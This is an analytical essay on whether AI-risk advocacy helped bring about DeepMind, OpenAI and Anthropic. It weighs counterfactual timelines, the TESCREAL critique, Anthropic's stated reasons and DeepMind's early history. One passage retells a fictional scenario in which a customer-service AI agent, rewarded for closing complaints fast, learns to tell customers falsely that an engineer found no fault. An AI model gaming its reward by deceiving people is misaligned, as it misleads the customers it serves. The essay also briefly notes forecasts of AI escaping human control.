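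Altman's recollections raise a further difficulty for this view. *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him telling Bloomberg, "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014." He recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. Several people had recommended Sutskever, so Altman followed him around a conference until he caught him in a hallway. Altman's 2023 post about Yudkowsky described AGI as similarly far from the mainstream when DeepMind was looking for money.

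Separate groups are more likely to invent the same thing at the same time when many people are working on it. If talking about AGI could damage a career, few people were trying to start AGI companies, so the chance that another group would have started one at the same time was small. The stigma also makes the advocates more important, because they ran some of the few places where a scientist could discuss AGI with rich people who took the subject seriously.

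Altman has a reason to exaggerate the stigma, since it makes him look braver for founding a lab. Google bought DeepMind in the same year that he describes, so at least one large company was not put off. The stigma attached much more to declaring AGI as a goal than to working on neural networks. In 2012 Sutskever helped build AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier ones, and after that researchers could train ever larger networks without embarrassment as long as they did not say what the networks might lead to. The stigma is therefore a serious problem for the claim that similar labs would have appeared at similar dates, but a smaller one for the claim that similar models would have.

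### Profit without inevitability

The journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that profit drives the AI race but denies that this makes it inevitable. His 2026 book *Obsolete* treats AGI as a machine that produces labour. Its owner could replace wages with capital, which he thinks is why investors have put so much money into it. Companies that compete without regulation will also spend only as much on safety as helps them compete. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes his approach as political economy seen from above, with little interest in individual workplaces.

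Lovely disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about whether the race can be stopped. In *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), he calls stopping it "ambitious, but eminently achievable". He was persuaded partly by the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) opens with Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible", and argues instead that people make it happen.

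If Lovely is right about profit, the advocates had little to do with the race since ChatGPT, because by then any large technology company could see that there was money to be made. Profit explains the earlier years less well. In 2010 nobody had made money from AGI, and OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit. Lovely said in Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that "a tiny group of people" is behind the project. If the group was also small at the start, it is less likely that others would have taken its place, and what persuaded its members to begin matters more.

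## The view that advocacy put more careful people in charge

Some people accept most of the critics' history and draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their donors helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic get started. But they think somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, so the advocates mainly changed who built it, for the better. Holden Karnofsky reasoned similarly when he defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a way to influence how the lab handled safety.

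One LessWrong reader recalled having expected, ten years earlier, that AGI would come from the finance industry or from what the reader called blind, mercenary organisations such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The reader considered it a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI were in the lead instead, and credited Yudkowsky with bringing this about. The advocates may have changed who ran the research, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft's money and computers, so two of the companies this reader feared ended up paying for much of the work.

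### A history with no warnings in it

The fullest defence of this view is a short story on LessWrong about a "quiet" road to AGI. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried about AI, though they did in real life. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

AlexNet, the program that made neural networks respectable, still appears in the story, but companies buy chips and refit their data centres years later than they really did. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs lead the field. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, come out of work on machine translation and catch on because companies can easily train them on many chips at once. This step is the best supported in the story, because the author gives reasons for it and Google researchers working on translation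 did introduce the transformer in 2017. The delay in buying chips has much less support. The author says that investment would have started more slowly without labs devoted to AGI, but the length of the delay is invented for the story.

In the scenario, cloud providers begin selling language models in 2021 as one more piece of infrastructure. The models are somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in quality, and nobody has budgeted for safeguards. The author also gives reasons for the lack of safeguards, because training a model on people's judgments costs money and a vendor can leave harmful output for the customer to deal with. Hobbyists then discover that much larger models work much better, but they can't afford to continue, and the big firms quietly copy them. The author narrates these later events without arguing for them.

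In the story, the first accidents come in 2025. A telecom company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. Companies respond to such failures by adding monitoring screens, because the savings far outweigh the embarrassment. Regulators also react one case at a time, and nobody calls for a pause.

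After that, progress speeds up. The quiet world reaches GPT-3.5's level of computing in 2025 and models the size of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years late. But the later models cost a few million dollars each instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 firms spend billions, and by 2028 the quiet world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control. The delay shrinks from about three years to one, and hardly anyone uses it to work on safety.

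The author says that none of this is evidence. The author tells the story to challenge a different fiction, in which a world without these labs would have had more time and used it to solve the safety problem.

### Why a late start could mean a steeper climb

The last part of the story depends on a hardware overhang, the cheap computing power available to labs that start late. In an example with invented figures, the price of computing halves every two years. In the first scenario, an AGI lab trains a $1 million model in 2015 and doubles its budget every year, so it trains a $1 billion model in 2025. Its largest model uses a little under three times as much computing power each year as the year before.

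In the second world, nobody tries until 2025, when $1 million buys 32 times as much computing as it did in 2015, so even the first attempt is impressive. A rich company sees the result and raises its budget tenfold every year. The computing used for its largest model grows about 14-fold a year, and it trains its own $1 billion model in 2028. The second world reaches that point three years late, but it goes from a $1 million model to a $1 billion one in three years instead of ten. If people can learn to control AI only by watching successive models and fixing what goes wrong, they have lost seven years of practice.

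Most of the steepness in this example comes from the budget, not the price of chips. Even if chips had never become cheaper, the late company would still be growing tenfold a year and the early lab twofold. So the argument only works if a company can multiply its spending very quickly and someone can sell it that many chips. In reality, orders from AI companies paid for much of the growth in chip production. One defender of the labs, challenged on this point in another forum discussion, agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips but still thought an earlier start meant a more gradual climb at the end.

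The quiet timeline relies on an invented coincidence to supply enough chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In the story, pandemic shortages and pressure from European regulators lead it to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others, so factories expand in time to meet demand from AI. The story doesn't explain why DeepMind's absence would lead to this. Without the licensing, the late starters would have to wait for chips and progress would be slower. The story also has training data grow within months from trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, to quintillions, which is far more text than the public web contains.

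Another reader doubted that the two worlds would have differed so much. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, films were full of robot uprisings, and forecasters such as Kurzweil had published dates for human-level computers. This reader guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a direct replacement, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind, with different companies building it and less work on alignment. The reader meant this as an objection, but it makes the advocates look better than the story does, because they would have brought about the extra safety work while speeding up AI by less than a year.

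The author replied that people who reason this way treat technology as predetermined, and pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades when nobody was excited about it. But if large language models could have languished too, then the enthusiasts made them arrive much sooner, as the critics say. A defender of the labs can argue that the speed-up was small because cheap hardware would soon have led somebody else to try, or that the founders were important because nobody else would have tried, but it is hard to argue both.

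### The founders' own case

Anthropic's founders have made the argument for careful developers in at least three forms, the first of which was about research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said a major reason for the company's existence was that it was "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, including Constitutional AI (in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against written principles), work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it.

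The essay admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off". Safety research could hasten the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems much less capable than the best ones. The company generally did not publish research that only made models more capable, and it held back the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022.

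By January 2026 the emphasis had shifted from what careful people could learn to whom they would displace. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, calls the company "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than with less careful developers. This argument depends on powerful AI coming regardless, a condition that a company helps bring about if it makes AI arrive sooner.

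The third form concerns influence on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that a company which built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. Other companies could adopt its safety methods, and they would have to match its practices to attract the best staff. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

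Three years earlier, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, the software researcher Matuschak had asked why other labs would take any notice of the company's safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment is an answer, though he has the most to gain from its being true, and it works best for practices that job applicants can see. Matuschak also complained that the essay ignored incentives. He thought founders, investors and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist it needed a long defence. Amodei now says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Only a comparison with other labs can test that claim about the company's conduct.

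Each form of the argument depends on a different fact. The research argument fails if outsiders could study the best models without owning a lab, and Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. But they have that access because a company chose to grant it, and the firms in the quiet timeline would have had no reason to. The replacement argument fails if a new careful lab adds to the race instead of displacing a careless one. The influence argument can still hold in that case if rivals improve enough to outweigh the harm from their speeding up.

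The founders' history also counts against the claim that AI was coming regardless. Anthropic says that several of its future founders worked out in 2019 how reliably models improve with size, and that the same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In the quiet timeline, that discovery comes years later. The forum defender of the labs accepted that releasing GPT-3 had sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it was better for such models to come early, while computing was expensive.

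### Time to do what?

A later start could have set safety work back or given it more time, depending on when useful safety work becomes possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of that time could not plan, deceive or cheat well enough to justify the delay. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He said that researchers learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

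This helps the defenders less than they might hope. The early lab in the example above had seven more years of development than the late one, but if Amodei is right, it spent most of them on models too simple to teach it much about dangerous ones. The time people have with models just below the dangerous level matters most. Amodei wrote his essay partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, as AI did more of the work of building its successors. So an early start has not made the final stage of progress gradual, although a late start might have made it even faster. The early years did yield something, since Anthropic says it could not have developed Constitutional AI without earlier work on RLHF, but such methods took a few years to develop rather than ten.

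Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek a deal with China. If he is right, any years lost because of the early labs were valuable, provided that somebody would have spent them on safety.

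Without the early warnings about AI risk, the labs might have come later, but hardly anyone would have used the delay to work on alignment. That comparison is right for judging the advocacy as a whole, but not for judging the decision to found Anthropic in 2021. By then *Superintelligence* had been published, and MIRI and Open Philanthropy already existed and could have used a delay. How much they would have achieved depends on whether people can solve alignment before the AI they want to align exists. Shane Legg thought in 2008 that anyone who tried would miss important things. MIRI came closest to trying when it turned to mathematical research in 2013, but it had a small staff and a fraction of any lab's money.

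### Caution or confidence

People who worry about AGI start a company to build it only if they also believe they can do so safely, and they may be wrong. Suppose ten people read *Superintelligence* and each estimates the chance that a lab they founded would cause a catastrophe, with estimates ranging from 2 to 60 per cent. The person who says 60 goes to work on policy, and the person who says 2 founds a lab. If the true figure is near the middle, the movement has made many people worried but put the most optimistic of them in charge.

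The dispute over Amodei's 2026 essays fits this pattern. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that all will go well if everyone does their job. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according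 to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

All these people take the danger seriously, and the one who runs a lab is the most confident that he can manage it. That may be because confident people are more likely to end up running labs, but it could also be because he has spent years working with the models, or because he has a large financial stake, which can affect anyone's judgment.

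Amodei's history suggests that for some founders the ambition came first. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and that he understood the risks soon afterwards. But he had been on one of Tallinn's calls with Karnofsky in 2011, so he had probably heard the warning before he took up AI. If medicine drew him in anyway, the advocates made a future lab founder more worried without making him an AI researcher, as this view requires. However, this is his own account of his motives, in an essay that defends his company.

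Even an overconfident founder may be safer than the person who would probably have founded the lab instead. Someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent has a reason to spend something on reducing it from the start. In the quiet timeline, a few labs start funding safety research only in 2026, because misbehaving models cost them money, and safety does not seem urgent until about 2028, when it is probably too late. But the cloud companies in that timeline are in no hurry to build AGI either for most of the story. They sell customer service and contract drafting, and they train a bigger model when they expect it to be profitable. A founder who thinks the first AGI will decide humanity's future, and who does not trust anyone else to build it, has a reason to train the next model long before it can make money.

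## The view that the warnings and the labs came from one movement

Some critics think that the wish to build AGI and the fear of it grew from the same ideas, and that the same people and donors spread both. They conclude that nobody can work out what would have happened without the warnings by removing them from history and leaving the rest in place. People who blame the early advocates for the AI race and people who credit them with better labs both make that comparison.

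The best known of these critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru studied bias in AI at Google until 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her for raising concerns about language models. Torres spent years in the movement they now criticise.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday. The acronym covers seven overlapping sets of ideas. The first two are transhumanism and Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which Max More's institute led. The next two are singularitarianism, the belief that a machine will improve itself until it far exceeds people, and cosmism, the aim of settling and re-engineering the universe. The last three are rationalism (the LessWrong community), effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that the far future matters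 enormously in deciding what to do now. In a public conversation with Gebru, which Truthdig published as a transcript titled *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they invented the word to save space, because describing Bostrom alone had required most of the labels.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists the evidence Gebru and Torres used: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. From the histories they trace a line of descent. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population over many generations by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists, among whom Gebru and Torres count transhumanists, hoped that genetic engineering could do it in a single generation. This claim has some solid support. The biologist Julian Huxley,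 who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the descent matters more for judging the movement's values than for explaining the labs, because DeepMind could have had the same founders and investors whatever Huxley had believed.

They claim that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, even though many people working on AGI do not hold them. Torres explains the reasoning in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article. Believers want "posthumans" to spread through the universe. They think a superintelligent machine could bring this about but an uncontrolled one could prevent it forever, so humanity "must build AGI as quickly as possible" while making sure that its builders can control it.

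The critics think the hope and the fear belong together because the same arithmetic supports both. Torres cites a longtermist estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the reachable universe, against 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by only one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would still, on average, make room for 10<sup>18</sup> lives, hundreds of millions of times the number of people in poverty today. Anyone who accepts this calculation will think AGI is the most important thing in the world, whether they expect it to save that future or destroy it.

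Few people needed that calculation to worry about AI, though. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in a magazine with roots in effective altruism, the writer Ozy Brennan points out that people who fear AI generally expect the danger within decades. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody in 30 years has reason enough to care without considering future generations.

Gebru sees the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse from AI as "two sides of the same coin". She described the sequence from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic as a cycle, and extended it to Musk's company xAI. Musk signed a Future of Life Institute open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and then launched xAI.

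She was wrong to say that Musk announced xAI the day after the letter. He had registered the company earlier that month and announced it in July. But the correct dates strengthen her argument, because when Musk called for a pause, he had already set up a company that would have to ignore it.

Fear plays a large part in this cycle, because each new lab begins with someone's alarm about the last one. Gebru agrees on this with Habryka and Landau-Taylor, who think the warnings backfired, but unlike them she sees nothing accidental about the cycle. In her view, people who believe that only they can save humanity will respond to a dangerous project by starting their own. She also thinks this belief suits rich donors, because they can act on it by protecting the distant future without changing what they do now.

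The paper also lists billionaires who hold these ideas or share the vision behind them, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen, and says they have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total is a poor guide to funding in the years when the labs began. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute and MIRI about $1.6 million over a decade. None of the three kinds of evidence includes a comparison with AI projects outside the network, which would be needed to show that the ideas made the difference.

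### How the community sustains itself

In the same issue of the journal, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote less about the movement's origins and more about how it works. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examines how people who worry about AI risk develop and maintain what it calls an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They qualitatively analyzed four places where members do this: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

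The four practices support one another. A forecast that AGI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent. Career advisers tell newcomers where to work. Newcomers also find papers to read on the forums, and they can win prize money for work on problems the community has chosen. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these practices fuse moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring both with them. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, decides to reduce the risks from AI, and ends up at a technology company building large language models. They say many real careers are much like the student's.

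Fortune's reporting supports this view. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) says that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it with parallel ones, so it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or behaves like other small research fields. They also date the movement's arrival in the mainstream to around 2022, when FTX's charitable fund gave it large sums. All three labs existed by then, so the study is much better evidence about who staffed the labs later than about why anyone founded them.

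It also does not independently confirm Gebru and Torres, because both papers appeared in a special issue, First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), whose editors had a thesis of their own. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, is better confirmation because Siméon Campos works on AI risk himself. They write that the charities in this field have "coevolved" with transhumanist and rationalist culture from the start, and that MIRI originally aimed to speed up AGI. They also mention a criticism that supports the other side, which is that only a minority of the people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in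 technical AI research. Most of the people able to build the models must therefore have come from somewhere else.

### Two books and an article

Karen Hao, a journalist who began reporting on OpenAI in 2019, takes up the same theme in *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes "boomers", who expect AGI to bring abundance, and "doomers", who expect it to bring ruin. She argues that both believe almost religiously that AGI is coming, and that both conclude people like themselves should control it. Hao also argues that training ever larger models on ever more chips was a choice that OpenAI made and rivals then copied. If she is right, the ideology affected what kind of AI the industry built as well as when.

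In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, examines predictions ranging from superintelligence to cities on Mars. He finds little science behind either the promised paradise or the predicted catastrophe. He thinks rich technologists like these futures because they turn every problem into a technical one and make the growth of their companies look like a moral duty. His account is damaging to the movement, but it also makes the movement's ideas less important as causes. If billionaires adopted the ideas to justify what they already wanted to do, they would probably have found another justification without Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

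In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in November, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. Torres (2026) describes the financial ties in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, which calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its sale of shares to the public to send billions of dollars to the movement's causes. A charity that expects money from Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to avoid supporting policies that would ruin them, even if its staff are sincere.

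But effective altruists are still speaking out. Forlini reports that in September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism as a dangerous ideology of doom to discredit calls for AI regulation. Both complaints can be fair, because some effective altruists work for the companies and others campaign to restrain them. Williams's argument also concerns ties that mostly formed after the labs did. A conflict of interest in 2026 can explain why a movement fails to stop a company, but not why someone founded it.

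### Shared beliefs and opposite conclusions

Many people who held these ideas did not want anyone to build AGI. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to hasten it, now wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen says that delaying AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented. Torres replies that the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgment that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

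That is a fair description of their hopes, but whether they start a lab or try to close one depends on the probability. The policy also does not depend on the philosophy. Brennan notes that Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and Yudkowsky want much the same thing for different reasons. The claim that believers must build AGI as quickly as possible is false of a large part of the movement.

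Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange: that human minds are not special, that the future will become very odd very soon, and that our descendants, human or otherwise, should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would think the two parties agreed about nearly everything, since both believe in elections and free speech. The comparison also answers the claim that one can't work out what would have happened without the warnings. Both parties depend on liberal democracy, yet historians can sensibly ask how the country would have developed without one of them.

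A common origin does not show that either side caused the other. If an older excitement about superhuman machines produced both the labs and the warnings, the labs would have been founded even without the warnings. The TESCREAL thesis can therefore be used to defend the advocates in part, although its proponents are much more hostile to them than Habryka is. On this view, the warnings are to blame only where they had an effect of their own, for example by giving founders the idea or the money for a lab. Alarm about DeepMind had such an effect when it led Musk to help found OpenAI.

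The wish to build general AI and the fear of it are both older than the movement. The researchers who named the field of AI in the 1950s already hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence in a machine. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good made the argument about self-improving machines in 1965. The critics can reply, with good evidence, that most AI researchers had given up on general intelligence by the 1990s and that transhumanists revived the goal. Goertzel co-edited the first book titled "Artificial General Intelligence", published in 2007, and Legg had suggested the phrase to him.

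Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main inventors of modern neural networks, developed similar fears in 2023. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres recalled that people in the movement had struggled years earlier to convince scientists like them. Gebru said that neither man had belonged to the bundle, but she attributed Bengio's change of mind to a talk with Tegmark and Hinton's to his former student Sutskever. They were therefore not wholly independent of the movement. But people had made the argument to such scientists for a decade without success, and the difference by 2023 was that the models worked better. Hinton himself gave a technical reason, that many copies of a digital model can immediately share what each one learns.

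In her account of the two men, Gebru describes a merger between deep learning researchers, who had worked on neural networks for decades, and people from the TESCREAL world who ran companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. This is an important concession, because it means the two groups had been separate, and one of them could have carried on without the other.

### Which part to take away

The critics are right that "the advocacy" covers several different things. Anyone who asks what would have happened without it has to specify what they are removing, because the answer depends on that choice.

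| Removed from history | What disappears with it | What probably remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fear of AGI | *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, Musk's stated reason for starting OpenAI | A Singularity Institute that still wants to build AGI, and its Summits |
| Effective altruism | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, FTX's investment in Anthropic | DeepMind, and OpenAI as its founders launched it |
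| The whole transhumanist network from 1988 | The Extropian list, the Singularity Institute, the Summits, LessWrong | Neural networks, graphics chips, and research groups in universities and large companies |

Even a single row leaves much unspecified. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. A movement that had worked only on the first two would still have been effective altruism. In *anormative's quick takes*, the forum writer anormative thinks it plausible that the movement would have had different members with different values if a few moments had gone differently.

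The top row matters most for judging the warnings, but it is the hardest to imagine because the same people often spread both fear of AGI and excitement about it. When Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, he could mean Yudkowsky's youthful enthusiasm for reaching the Singularity soon, his essays warning against it, or his role as the host who, according to Campos and Schiff, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Without the warnings, the young Yudkowsky would still have been trying to build AGI, and he might still have introduced the founders to Thiel.

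## Could DeepMind have been founded and funded without these ties?

DeepMind is the hardest of the three labs to imagine without the AI-risk network. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman sought funding in 2010, when almost nobody would pay for work on AGI, and they met their first large investor, Thiel, through the Singularity Summit. Whether DeepMind could have existed without the network depends on how the founders came to want an AGI company and who else might have funded it.

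The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026). *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Mallaby as saying that he talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and to 100 people around him. Mallaby openly admires Hassabis, and Hassabis has told some of these stories many times, so evidence from before anyone knew that DeepMind would succeed deserves extra weight.

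### What drew Legg and Hassabis to AGI

In 2000 Legg was working for Ben Goertzel, whose company was trying to build a general AI, when Yudkowsky came to give a talk. In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, Keach Hagey traces Legg's interest in superintelligence to this talk, as does Legg himself. But Yudkowsky was only beginning to doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be good, so Legg may have come away more excited than afraid.

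Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he came to expect AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make methods that could use more of both increasingly valuable, so somebody would look for them and find them. Better methods would in turn make computers and data more valuable, which would draw in more investment. He worked out that in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

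According to TIME, Legg was a software engineer when he made the forecast, and he took it seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland, and his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a prize. In it he tried to define intelligence mathematically, as the ability to do well across many different environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Hutter had shown in theory how to build an agent that would do well by this measure. It combines an extremely good predictor of what comes next with a search through possible actions and a reward to aim for. No computer could carry out the calculation for the ideal version, but the theory gave Legg a technical reason to think that AGI was a problem people could solve.

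Legg would very probably have pursued AGI even without Yudkowsky's talk. He already worked for Goertzel, who wanted to build it, and he came across Kurzweil's book soon after the talk. Neither the job nor the book depended on the Singularity Institute. The talk may have done more to make him think about the dangers. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. It is less certain that he would have pursued AGI without the transhumanist movement as a whole, since Goertzel and Kurzweil both belonged to it.

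Hassabis came to AGI by another route. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Tim Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby said that Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Mallaby said that in his late teens Hassabis read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds and machines, and concluded that a large enough computer could do whatever a brain does. Hassabis gave a similar account in *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview that DeepMind commissioned. He said he had been thinking about a company like DeepMind for a long time and had chosen subjects and jobs that would give him the skills for it.

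Hassabis may remember his path to AGI as more planned than it was, as successful people often do. Millicosm's *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, dates his ambition to build AGI only to the end of his doctorate, in his early thirties. But his earlier career fits a longer-held ambition reasonably well. He worked on the computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager, studied computer science at Cambridge, and founded a games studio, Elixir, which promised hundreds of characters with their own personalities in its main project. The hardware of the time could not run the game as he had imagined it, and the studio later closed. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, studying memory and imagination because he hoped to give both to machines. He made all these choices before he had any involvement with the Singularity Summit, and LessWrong's *Book review* quotes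 Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

### The lecture in 2009

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Mallaby told Ferriss that a talk Legg gave that year "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In a video of the talk, Legg argues that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030 and may do things people can't control. When someone in the audience complains that he has offered no remedy, Legg repeats the question of how to stop it and giggles. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is too absurd to take in.

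This may be a talk Legg gave on 31 October 2009 at Birkbeck College, near his university. David Wood described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). Legg spoke about machine superintelligence for most of the afternoon to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. He ended with a slide called the Halloween Scenario. It assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have strong algorithms for neural networks and understand how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful. But nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe.

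The year and subject match Mallaby's description, and videos of the Birkbeck talk went online too. But the dates in the two forecasts are some years apart, so Mallaby may have meant another lecture. If it was the same one, a transhumanist group hosted the lecture that led to the partnership behind DeepMind. The two men would probably have met without it, though, because they worked at the same university and both wanted to build AI by learning from the brain, a plan very few scientists in London would admit to.

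The Halloween talk also suggests that a warning may not be enough to make a scientist hold back. Legg described a future in which AGI comes before anyone knows how to make it safe, and within a year he was raising money to build it. He had explained his reasoning on his blog that August, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute thought that only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably safe design could succeed. Legg called this betting on one horse, and expected it to fail. He wanted "a kind of AGI VC company" to fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team was getting close to AGI, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

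A year before he met Thiel, Legg was already thinking about a private organisation to fund AGI research, an idea he developed partly by disagreeing with the institute. DeepMind was a single laboratory rather than a fund for several, but Legg had the ambition to organise AGI research privately before he got any money through the network.

### The chess conversation

According to DeepMind, Hassabis found it almost impossible to raise money in 2010. He was offering a general technology with no product or date. Investors told him that this was work for universities and to come back when it worked. European venture capitalists wanted ten times their money within three to five years. Hassabis thought he could return a thousand times their investment, but only to someone willing to wait ten or even twenty years.

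A thousandfold return over twenty years is growth of about 41 per cent a year, less than the roughly 58 per cent a year of a tenfold return in five years. An ordinary fund would therefore have had no reason to prefer Hassabis's offer even if it had believed him, and it would have had to wait four times as long. Hassabis concluded that he needed a billionaire who had seen wild ambitions succeed and could afford to lose the money. He thought such people could be found in Silicon Valley but not in Europe.

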